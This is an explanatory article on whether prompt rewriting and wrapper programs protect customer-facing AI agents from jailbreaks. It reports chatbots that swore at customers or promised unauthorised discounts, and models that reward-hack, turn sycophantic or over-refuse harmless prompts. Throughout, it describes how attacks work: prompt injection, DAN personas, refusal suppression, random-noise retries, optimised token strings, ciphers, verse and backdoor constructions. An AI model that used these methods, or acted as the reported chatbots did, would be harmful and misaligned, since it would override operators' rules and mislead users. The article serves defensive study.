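# Do prompt rewriting and programmatic wrappers make public-facing AI agents harder to jailbreak?

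## Jailbreaks, public-facing agents and where a prompt transformation acts

A public-facing agent is a system built on a language model that takes messages from unvetted members of the public and may use tools on their behalf. A typical example is a shop's support assistant, which answers questions about orders, looks up parcels and sometimes issues refunds. The developer trains the model and decides what it should never produce. The operator, here the shop, deploys the model and adds other rules, such as a ban on inventing discounts. A jailbreak is a user message that gets the model to produce something the developer or operator has forbidden.

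Anyone can type anything into a public-facing agent, and some users will try to jailbreak it. One family of defences uses prompt transformations, which are steps that change, replace or surround the incoming text before the target model answers. The target model is the one that produces the answer and that the attacker wants to influence. A transformation can be as light as a reminder added after the user's message, or as heavy as a program that splits the job into fixed stages and calls the model separately for each. These defences are all meant to make the agent behave the same way however a request is phrased, so that an attacker gains nothing from clever phrasing.

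### One message through a support agent

Suppose a furniture shop runs an agent, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software already holds a system prompt, in which the operator sets out a persona, the refund rules and a list of tools the model may use. The software searches the shop's help pages and retrieves the returns policy. It then joins the system prompt, the policy, the conversation so far and the new message into one prompt and passes that to the target model.

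The model may write a reply. It may instead write a tool call, a line of structured text that names a function and its inputs, for instance a refund of £40 on a particular order. Software outside the model executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until a reply for the customer comes out. A defender can step in at each point, though with different instruments:

| Point | What a transformation can do | What else can act there |
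|---|---|---|
| The user's message arrives | Replace it with a paraphrase or summary, or produce several altered copies | An input guard can block it |
| Documents and tool results come in | Mark them as outside material, or strip parts out | A guard can scan them |
| The software assembles the prompt | Put markers around the user's text, or add a reminder after it | The operator can write better rules |
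| The model runs | Split the task into separate calls, each with a narrow slot for the user's text | The developer can retrain the model |
| The model proposes a tool call | Nothing, since the model has already answered | Ordinary code can check permissions and limits |
| The model writes a reply | Nothing, for the same reason | An output guard can withhold it |

A rewriter is a model or procedure that turns the user's message into different text. A guard is a separate classifier that allows or blocks a message or an answer without rewriting it. Because a rewriter always lets some text through, an attack can survive in altered form. Retraining leaves the text alone and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, makes similar distinctions. It separates detection from mitigation, and divides mitigation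 into processing the input, training the model, intervening in its internals and processing its output.

Transformations are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Methods that leave the weights alone work on a model exactly as its developer released it, as Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. A furniture shop can therefore use them without a training pipeline.

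The tool-call row deserves more attention because an output guard that reads the final reply cannot stop a refund that has already gone out. Hong and colleagues note this limit for output checks in general. Some failures at this point are unrelated to the wording of the prompt. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) describes an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of Instagram. Outsiders asked it to send password-reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the accounts, and the system did so because a separate piece of code failed to check that the addresses matched. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* put the number of people affected at 20,225. This was not strictly a jailbreak, and no prompt rewriter would have helped, because the request was ordinary and the missing check belonged in the code.

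### Why the model gets everything as one text

A prompt combines text from sources of very different standing (the shop, its documents and a stranger), but the model receives it as a single string of tokens, or word fragments. The chat template is the format that joins the parts. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), a developer's account of its own model, treats the template's speaker labels and separators as design decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the reserved tokens that mark the start of a user's or an assistant's turn as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse. So the model learns the boundary in training, and nothing in the system enforces it. The labels are also coarse. In the scheme in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the "user" role can carry tool results as well as a person's words.

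Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database command into a web form and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping command and data apart, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. On this view, marking the data or training the model to rank its sources can lower the risk but may never remove it. David C therefore puts more weight on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, and passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to match that party's. By this rule, a public-facing agent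 processing a stranger's text should have only the privileges of a stranger.

The learned boundary is weaker in some models than in others. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on sets of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five different ways to capitalise the same field name, and varied only how each instruction reached the model. When an operator's line at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model tested usually followed a later line. The two gpt-oss models, whose developer trained them to rank system messages above user messages, mostly followed the operator's line. More surprisingly, in tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's text less often when it was in the real system message than when the same text was labelled and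 placed first in a user message. This was true with step-by-step reasoning on or off.

These tests involved no attackers, and the 14 models did not include the strongest commercial ones, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to a shop's agent. But they suggest that prioritizing the system role is a trained tendency that can fail, and its strength depends on who trained the model and how.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

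The user is the adversary in a jailbreak but may be innocent in a prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, turn it against its user or operator. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Much of the literature calls the two attacks "direct" and "indirect" prompt injection, which makes them sound more alike than they are.

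The difference matters a great deal to a defender. The operator knows where an injected document begins and ends, can mark it as data, and can tell the model not to follow instructions in it. In a jailbreak, the whole user turn is the attack, so the operator has no separate part to mark. The user turn is also the part of the prompt that the agent exists to act on. If the shop tells its model to ignore every instruction in the customer's message, the customer with the broken lamp cannot ask for a refund.

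Bayoumi and colleagues nonetheless tested injection defences on jailbreaks, counting how many of 300 harmful requests from a standard benchmark succeeded against two small open models. Three of the defences add text that simulates deleting the message, or pretends that the task is already complete, and then repeat the request. On Qwen2.5-7B, these three did not lower the success rate, which was 34.0% with no defence and between 34.0% and 38.0% with them. On Llama-3.1-8B, they cut it from 21.7% to between 12.3% and 16.3%, so Bayoumi and colleagues' conclusion that such methods give no protection against jailbreaks is too strong. Spotlighting, another injection defence, wraps the text in markers and tells the model to treat it as data. It lowered the rate on both models, to 20.3% on Qwen and 7.0% on Llama. A defence built for injection can therefore give some protection against jailbreaks,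 but its results on injected documents do not show how much.

### Content nobody should get, and conduct one operator forbids

Some outputs, such as usable help with making a weapon, are unacceptable in any deployment. Developers train their models to refuse these, so an attacker has to overcome the training as well as the operator's instructions. Other outputs are unacceptable only in particular deployments. A rude poem about a delivery company is fine when a comedian asks for it, but not when the model is working as that company's help desk. In that case, the operator's instructions and any software the operator has built around the model may be the only safeguards.

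That is roughly what happened to the parcel firm DPD in January 2024. The BBC, in *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, reported that a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, got the firm's support chatbot to swear, call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and criticise the firm in a haiku. One post about it drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat.

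Beauchamp asked the chatbot in plain English to name better delivery firms and to express exaggerated hatred of this one. A rewriter that looks for scrambled characters or elaborate role-play would have found very little to remove. One that reduced every message to a parcel number and a type of query would probably have blocked his requests, but it would also have made the chatbot much less flexible.

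A chatbot's promises can cost a company money as well as embarrass it. The BBC also mentions a car dealership's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar; VentureBeat gives the model's normal starting price as $58,195. Such a promise may be legally binding. Fortune (2024) reports that a tribunal ruling required Air Canada to honour an unauthorised discount from its chatbot.

Published tests mostly cover the first kind of harm. Bayoumi et al. and Hong et al. both use lists of harmful requests, so an operator who mainly worries about refunds and discounts has to extrapolate from their figures.

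### How to read a success rate

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden goals an attacker achieves within a stated number of attempts. That number is the attempt budget. A goal counts as achieved if any one of the attempts works:

attack success rate at N attempts = goals achieved within N attempts ÷ goals tried

A defence's reported failure rate depends heavily on the attacker's budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a defence lets through 5% of attempts and, for simplicity, that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.05)^N, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and above 99% for a hundred. A better defence that lets through only 2% of attempts has a rate of 18% over ten attempts. If the first vendor advertises "5%" and the second "18%", and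 neither states the budget, a buyer comparing the two figures will pick the worse product.

Real attempts are not independent, because some goals succeed almost immediately and others hardly ever do. On undefended Qwen2.5-7B, Bayoumi and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.0% with one attempt per goal and 74.3% with up to ten, compared with the 98% expected if attempts were independent. The rate still more than doubled, and defended models also show a large rise. A determined customer could easily make more than ten attempts. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shopper who reportedly spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot up to an 80% discount, though the story rests on a social media post.

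Those two Qwen figures also come from different kinds of test. A static evaluation uses attack prompts fixed in advance and not written against the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises or optimises prompts against the defended system. The ten-attempt test was adaptive. A second language model wrote an attack prompt, read the reply, and rewrote the prompt after each failure.

Even with the budget stated, an attack's success rate depends on five components listed by Hong and colleagues: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of goals and the judge, usually another model, that decides what counts as success. A defence can look pointless on the wrong sample. Bayoumi and colleagues set aside two benchmarks because attacks on undefended models succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, which left little to improve. A rate can also be low because the model isn't capable enough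 to follow the attack. In tests by Hong and colleagues, five small models run locally gave a harmful answer to a plain request but not to its disguised version in 20.3% of cases, against 4.2% for the larger hosted models. Sometimes the small model could not follow the disguised version.

Finally, an agent that declines everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also count false refusals, where the defended system declines a harmless request. A common test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. In tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 9.6% of them with no defence in place. Ordinary customers would see a far lower rate, since the prompts are designed to provoke refusals. The useful figure for a defence is how much it adds to that baseline.

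## Why consistent behaviour across phrasings might prevent jailbreaks

Language models often refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. Many jailbreaks exploit this by rewording a forbidden request until the model grants it. If a program converted every wording of a request into one standard text before passing it to the target model, every attempt would get the same answer.

Write M for the target model, x for the user's message and T for the transformation. Without a defence the user gets M(x), and with it M(T(x)). The defence works as intended if it meets an invariance condition:

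T(x) = T(x′) whenever x and x′ are wordings of the same request

M then receives identical input for both wordings. Many deployed models generate text partly at random, so an attacker can still resend a message and hope that one attempt works, but the chance of success no longer depends on the phrasing.

Invariance does not settle what the answer will be. For the system to be safe, M must also refuse the standard text.

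### How much wording matters

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests in five forms each: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original form and an unsafe response in at least one other. Chance does not explain this, because when they sent each original request five times to two of the models, at the most repeatable setting, none of the 370 went from a safe response to an unsafe one.

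No single type of rewording stood out as dangerous. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six showed a clear difference, and in most of those six the reworded requests got safer responses. Failures came from particular pairings of request and wording, so a defence that only looks for, say, Chinese text would miss most of them. Rewording also affected harmless requests, with 6% to 18% of the XSTest prompts going from answered to refused in at least one rewording.

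Changing only the grammar of a request can have a larger effect. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands as questions, statements, conditionals and other forms, and tried each ten times on 16 open models. Conditionals were the most effective form of attack on every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over the plain command. Yet a simple classifier could use the models' internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones about equally well in every form. Its accuracy was only around 70%, but its consistency suggests that the models still registered the harm and failed to act on it.

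Klerings and colleagues trace the problem to training data that consists mostly of commands. Training on more varied data cut the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%. A developer may therefore be able to remove much of this sensitivity by retraining, in which case a transformation would help less.

According to *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), adding one irrelevant harm-related word to a prompt that a model otherwise answers can raise its refusal rate by up to 49 points. Replacing one ordinary word with a synonym in a harmless prompt can lower the refusal rate by up to 28 points.

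In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024) use a model without safety training to write several harmful answers to a request, then ask another model which questions could have produced those answers. The resulting questions read like ordinary ones. In a talk, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) reports that GPT-4o refused every original request on a standard benchmark, but the reworded requests had an attack success rate above 90%. The talk's written summary describes this as compliance with over 90% of reworded requests. However, Addepalli does not say how many attempts were allowed per request, and the method produces ten questions for each of several answers, so 90% is probably not the chance that any single rewording works.

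*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury) tested eight open models but included no harmful requests, so it is weaker evidence for the argument than its title may suggest. The models labelled news articles and had to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Rewording the instructions mostly left the labels unchanged but often broke the format. Qwen2.5-7B produced readable JSON 98.6% of the time with one wording and 31.2% with another, while Mistral-7B stayed between 96% and 98% across all wordings. Agents' tool calls are also structured text, so a transformation that rewords instructions could break them as a side effect.

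Most of the models in these studies are small or date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave more consistently across phrasings. The premise that wording affects whether a model refuses still looks solid.

### What consistency buys, and what it leaves open

Suppose each forbidden request has 100 wordings and the model grants 10 of them. An attacker who tries wordings at random, without repeats, has a 67% chance of success within ten attempts, 98% within thirty and 100% within ninety-one.

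If T picks one of the 100 wordings at random for each request and always uses it, the model will refuse about 90% of requests however users rephrase them. It will grant the other 10% to everyone on the first try, including people who wouldn't have searched for a wording that works.

When an attacker gets one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 10% with or without this defence. As the number of attempts grows, the rate stays at 10% with the defence but climbs towards 100% without it. A test that allows only one attempt would therefore not show the benefit.

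T must reword the same message the same way every time. If it draws a new wording each time, an attacker can resend one message until a rewording succeeds, with a 65% chance of success within ten attempts. This is a practical concern because a rewriter that is itself a language model may well produce different text on each run.

A sensible defender would choose a wording that the model tends to refuse, instead of choosing at random. The results of Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much is at stake. The table shows the share of the 370 harmful requests that got a harmful answer:

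| Model | Original wording | Safest single form | Any of the five forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8% | 25.1% |

The last column shows the figures for an attacker who can try all five forms. A perfect T that restored the original wording would reduce them to those in the first column, a drop of between a quarter and a little over half. The remaining successes are requests that the model grants in plain English, which consistency can't prevent. The "safest" column is too optimistic as a target because the best form for each model was chosen after the results were known. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, that form was the indirect question, which sometimes made the request milder.

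A T that rewrote every message into a form the model tends to refuse, such as a command, would block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In tests by Klerings and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2 2B refused all 100 harmful requests phrased as commands but answered 24 of them when they were phrased as conditionals. It also refused 25 of 100 harmless look-alikes phrased as commands, compared with 8 when they were phrased as conditionals.

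### Where the argument can break

The rewriter T takes the attacker's text as input, so if T is a language model, a message can steer it, either with instructions aimed at T or with phrasing that leads T to write something the model M will comply with. The attacker can then search for an x that makes M(T(x)) harmful, which is the same search as before with a rewriting step added.

The room this leaves depends on how many different texts T can produce. The furniture shop could reduce each message to an order number and one of six request types, and its staff could test all six in an afternoon. If T writes a free paragraph instead, it has nearly as many possible outputs as the model has possible inputs, so nobody can test them all.

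It is also unclear what counts as the same request. The questions that Addepalli and colleagues generate aren't strict paraphrases. Some may ask for only part of the forbidden answer, or ask in general terms how such things are done. To map them to the original request, T would have to work out what the answer is likely to contain and recognise it as harmful, which M failed to do. If T instead treats them as new requests, each has its own standard text and its own chance of getting through.

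The wording of a request sometimes contains evidence that the agent needs to judge it. For example, one customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. Another asks for a refund and admits to dropping the lamp, but wants to claim it arrived broken. A summariser that reduces both messages to "refund, damaged lamp" meets the invariance condition but removes the second customer's admission.

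Rewording tools can change the meaning of a request even when no attacker is trying to fool them. Zhou and colleagues had a model judge whether each rewording kept the original intent. The model judged that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions did, compared with 82% of the indirect questions. A T with a similar error rate would often give M a different request from the one the user made. This may be good for safety if the new request is harmless, but a customer with an unusual problem will get an answer to a different problem.

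### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two groups of researchers have proved that defences of roughly this kind must fail under certain conditions. The conditions matter more than the headlines.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give every prompt x a score f(x) for how badly the model behaves on it, and call the prompt safe if f(x) is below a limit τ. They show that no T can have all of these properties at once:

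- T is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- T leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- T is complete, so f(T(x)) < τ for every x.

The proof assumes that the space of prompts has no gaps and that f, like T, has no jumps. A path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one therefore reaches a prompt at the edge of the safe region, where the score is exactly τ. T leaves every safe prompt unchanged and, because it has no jumps, leaves the prompt at the edge unchanged too. That prompt's score after T is still τ, not below it, so T is not complete.

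On its own, this is a mild failure, because the prompt sits exactly on the limit. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that the score rises faster beyond the limit than T can lower it.

The theorem has little bearing on the consistency argument. A T that turns all wordings of a request into one routinely changes safe prompts, so it lacks the second property. A text rewriter can also produce very different outputs for similar inputs, in which case it lacks the first. Bhatt and colleagues also have a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete defence must send two different prompts to the same text and so lose information, but a consistency defence does this on purpose.

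The main theorem of Ball, Gluch and colleagues' *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025; conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, 2026) limits what a filter can detect if it runs much faster than the model it guards. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, they construct a model and a set of attack prompts that make the model produce harmful output, but that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long computation to open. The attacker hides an instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter doesn't, and uses the puzzle to steer the choice of words in an innocent-looking message.

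A separate theorem applies to T because it covers filters that may rewrite a prompt as well as reject it. Ball and colleagues define a class of permitted edits that sorts texts into groups, and the filter may replace a prompt with any other text in its group. They assume a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in text, that survives every permitted edit and that nobody can detect without a secret key. They then construct a model that produces harmful output if it finds the mark and otherwise behaves normally. The attacker holds the same key and sends marked messages that look innocent. Any efficient filter must either reject such a message or pass on a version that still triggers the model.

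The theorem proves that, if such watermarks exist, there is a model that no efficient rewriter of this kind can make safe. That model has a purpose-built back door and shares a key with the attacker, so the theorem doesn't establish how often rewriting fails on an ordinary commercial model. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside body imposing a filter needs one that works for every model, so one model it fails on is enough to rule it out. That is fair for a regulator, but a shop needs a filter that works on the model it has chosen. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, goes beyond what the theorems prove.

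The definitions also allow a very coarse T. The mark must survive every permitted edit and almost never appear in text written without the key. If T may reduce every message to one of six request types, the mark would have to survive in six short texts that innocent customers' messages also regularly produce, so no such mark can exist. The theorem applies to rewriters that keep much of the message's content, which are the ones a general-purpose assistant would need.

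### Training the model to be consistent

A developer can also pursue consistency by changing the model instead of the text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt, which contains a plain request, with a wrapped prompt, which puts the same request inside a jailbreak such as a role-play. The first of their two methods trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gave the clean one. The second trains the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped prompt resemble those on the clean one.

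For jailbreaks, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ordinary training on refusals written by an older model for comparison:

| Training | Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
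|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The drop from 67.8% to 2.9% is large, and the test included some kinds of jailbreak that were absent from training. But the model also answered fewer than three quarters of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from nearly all of them. There were only 105 of these prompts, and they were designed to resemble attacks, so ordinary customers would see a smaller effect.

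It is less clear that consistency caused the improvement. Irpan and colleagues selected their pairs in a way that made every target answer a refusal, so the first method amounts to training the model to refuse wrapped requests. Plain training on refusals from an older model came fairly close to the first method's results on Gemini. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B it did much better, cutting the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 3.9%, while the first method cut it to 33.7%. The jailbreaks were also static, so the figures don't show what an attacker could do after studying the trained model.

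A follow-up study found no benefit from consistency training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B to give consistent answers on jailbreak data. The attack success rate on ClearHarm was 51%, against 49% without the training. Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0% with the same method and a model of the same name. The two teams used different training set-ups, and the different starting rates suggest that they also tested different attacks. Even so, such conflicting results make the method hard to rely on.

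Gautam and colleagues also trained the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The training worked, but it raised the jailbreak success rate to 87%. They attribute the increase to the model learning to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should refuse.

Consistency training can also entrench a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency methods to models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, where a model games its tests, but usually increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Only a quarter of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. These models were often already sycophantic on the clean prompts, so training them to match their own clean answers spread the fault. The effect was strong in raw models and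 close to zero in models that already had ordinary instruction training, so a typical commercial model is probably at less risk. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the same danger, so they kept only requests whose clean version the model refused.

All this supports part of the argument for T. A model often answers a plain request better than a dressed-up version of it, and making the two answers match can stop many known jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes close to simulating a perfect T. As Gemma 2 2B read a question that included a user's wrong suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided following the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

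But the researchers could do this only because they started with the clean question from an existing benchmark and added the suggestion themselves. They call unwrapping arbitrary harmful prompts "impractical". A transformation at run time has to do that for every message, using only text the attacker may have written.

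## The kinds of jailbreak and what a transformation could do to each

How hard it is to recover the plain request depends on how the attacker disguises it. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) repeats a distinction from earlier work between two weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. In mismatched generalisation, the request comes in a form that safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher, so the model understands it but fails to refuse. With competing objectives, the attacker gives the model a goal that conflicts with refusing, such as staying in character.

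Rewriting should help more with mismatched generalisation than with conflicting goals, because it can put the request back into a familiar form. A conflicting goal is part of the message's meaning, so a faithful rewriter will tend to keep it.

### Success rates by family

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 attacks on six undefended models, with 100 harmful goals. They gave each family a fixed number of attempts per goal. For comparison, they also sent the plain request the same number of times. The table gives the range across the attacks in each family for four of the models:

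| Family | Attempts per goal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised token strings | 15 | 8–100% | 74–100% | 8–16% | 2–44% |
| Rules about the reply | 5 | 7–46% | 62–92% | 5–38% | 0–8% |
| Fixed personas | 5 | 33–59% | 2–64% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Disguises | 36 | 81–100% | 95–100% | 0–98% | 0–60% |
| Prompts written by another model | 80 | 33–94% | 59–95% | 34–87% | 1–17% |
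| Plain request | 5–80 | 16–27% | 46–67% | 7–11% | 5–9% |

The families' success rates can't be compared directly because the attacks used very different numbers of attempts. SequentialBreak, the strongest disguise, achieved 60% of goals on Claude Sonnet 4 after twelve passes through its three templates, and about 16% after a single pass.

The last row gives a rough idea of what perfect unwrapping could do. If T turned every SequentialBreak prompt back into the plain request, GPT-4o's rate at the same budget would fall from 98% to 8%. For fixed personas it would rise from 0% to 7%, because GPT-4o refuses the persona prompts more reliably than the plain requests. Unwrapping moves each attack's rate towards the plain-request rate, so it helps only if the wrapping was making the attack more successful.

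These models are no longer the newest, and Luo and Han switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model offered it. They later ran five of the attacks on two newer small models, again with reasoning off, using a different set of 200 goals. SequentialBreak achieved 7.5% of the goals on GPT-5.4-mini but 99.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. ReNeLLM, in which a second model rewords the request and nests it inside another task, achieved 52% on GPT-5.4-mini and 92% on Gemini. In pilot runs on the strongest commercial models, the attacks almost never worked. An operator who picks a cheap, fast model for a support agent therefore has more reason to worry about these attacks than one who pays for a top model.

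### Strings of odd tokens

Some attackers add a string to the request that looks like gibberish. They compute it on an open model whose internals they can inspect. Write x for the request, s for the string and y for an agreeable opening to the reply. The attacker looks for the string that makes this opening most likely:

s* = the s that maximises P(y | x followed by s)

The model's gradients show which token swaps are likely to raise this probability, so the search can improve the string step by step. The attacker then sends the finished string to the target model and hopes it works there too.

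A string computed on one model often fails on another. Luo and Han tested strings computed on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B using a method called DSN. The success rates were 93% and 97% on those two models and 94% on GPT-3.5, but 13% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

Rewriting should destroy these strings, since they depend on exact tokens and contain no meaning for a rewriter to preserve. The main danger is a rewriter that copies unfamiliar text verbatim, which a furniture shop might well ask for to keep order numbers intact.

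One attack in this group also wraps the request in a written template. Its success rate was 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, as shown in the table, and 74% on GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 2% for DSN on GPT-5.4-mini. A filter that blocks improbable text cut DSN's rate on Vicuna from 93% to 1% but left this attack at 100%. So most of its prompt is probably fluent, and a rewriter that removes only the odd string may leave in place the part that makes the attack work.

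### Many small random variations

Best-of-N needs no access to a model's internals and very little skill. The attacker keeps adding random noise to a request, by scrambling letters within words, changing capitals and altering characters, until one version works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on 159 harmful requests. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 50% and 41%. Making 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests on GPT-4o cost $9 in total.

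When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had worked again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. The attack relies on repeated attempts rather than on a particular misspelling. The noise makes the model's responses more varied, and the attacker keeps trying until one is harmful.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate to a power law:

−log(attack success rate) = a · N^(−b)

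Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are positive constants fitted for each model. As N grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A fit to only the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. Averaging over requests with very different chances of success can by itself produce curves of roughly this shape. A defender shouldn't rely on the formula far beyond the measured range.

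This family fits the consistency argument best. A rewriter that corrects spelling and capitals could map thousands of noisy versions to one clean request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 noisy attempts achieved 3.5 to 22 times as many goals as 500 plain ones, so the correction should remove most of the attack's advantage. When Hughes and colleagues also ran the model at its least random setting, resending the plain request hardly helped. A rewriter that guesses differently each time at a badly scrambled word would restore some of the variation.

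The attack also works on pictures and sound. With 7,200 attempts for each request, it succeeded on 56% of requests written inside images for GPT-4o and 71% of spoken requests for its voice version. A shop that accepts photographs of broken lamps would also need to extract and clean any text in the photographs.

### Personas and rules about the reply

The best-known jailbreaks tell the model to play a character with no restrictions. Luo and Han tried three of these, including DAN ("Do Anything Now"), and none still works on the better models in their table. Luo and Han suggest that developers have trained newer models against these fixed texts.

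A summariser that keeps only what the user wants done would drop the persona, while a paraphraser would probably just reword it. Paraphrasing could even make the jailbreak more likely to work if the model has learned to refuse the famous wording but not the idea behind it. None of these studies tested that, but it is an obvious thing for an evaluator to check.

A related trick sets rules for the form of the reply. In refusal suppression, for example, the attacker forbids the phrases that a model normally uses to decline. This worked for 38% of goals on GPT-4o, compared with 7% for the plain request. On Claude Sonnet 4, it worked for only 8%, compared with 5%. Again, a summariser has a good chance of removing the rule, but a paraphraser does not. Customers also ask for short answers or replies in Spanish, and a summariser that drops every such rule will annoy them.

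### Disguises

A disguise puts the request into a form that the target model can decode but that does not trigger a refusal. CodeAttack hides the request in the data of a program that the model has to complete. FlipAttack reverses the order of its words or letters, and MultiJail translates it into one of nine languages. SequentialBreak places the request among a series of other tasks, such as a question bank.

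Jailbreaks that use foreign languages are the easiest for a transformation to counter, because translating the message into English reveals the request. But the gain may be small on better models. MultiJail, a jailbreak of this kind, succeeded on 88% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B but never on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

With code and ciphers, the outcome depends on what the rewriter does:

- If it decodes the message, the target model sees the plain request and usually refuses.
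- If it can't decode the message and produces something garbled, the attack probably fails, but so does any customer's message that it garbles in the same way.
- If it copies the coded part, the attack gets through.
- If it carries out the task in the message instead of rewriting it, the rewriter itself may produce the forbidden text.

A shop will probably want a small, cheap model as its rewriter, but it may be unable to decode a disguised message that a larger target model can. In tests by Hong and colleagues, CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and presents it as a coding problem, drew harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 94% of requests and from Claude Sonnet 4 on 68%. The safest option is to instruct the rewriter to drop anything it cannot restate in plain words.

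A faithful rewrite doesn't remove a forbidden question buried in a list of others. Splitting the list and sending each question to the model separately should expose the forbidden one.

### Verse, persuasion and fiction

Bisconti and colleagues tested whether poetry alone can get a request past a model's training. They wrote 20 poems, each a short allegory ending in one explicit instruction, and sent them once to each of 25 models from nine developers. The poems succeeded 62% of the time, but they had no prose versions for comparison. The second test was more informative because it included that comparison. They used a model to convert 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark into verse, and the average success rate rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse.

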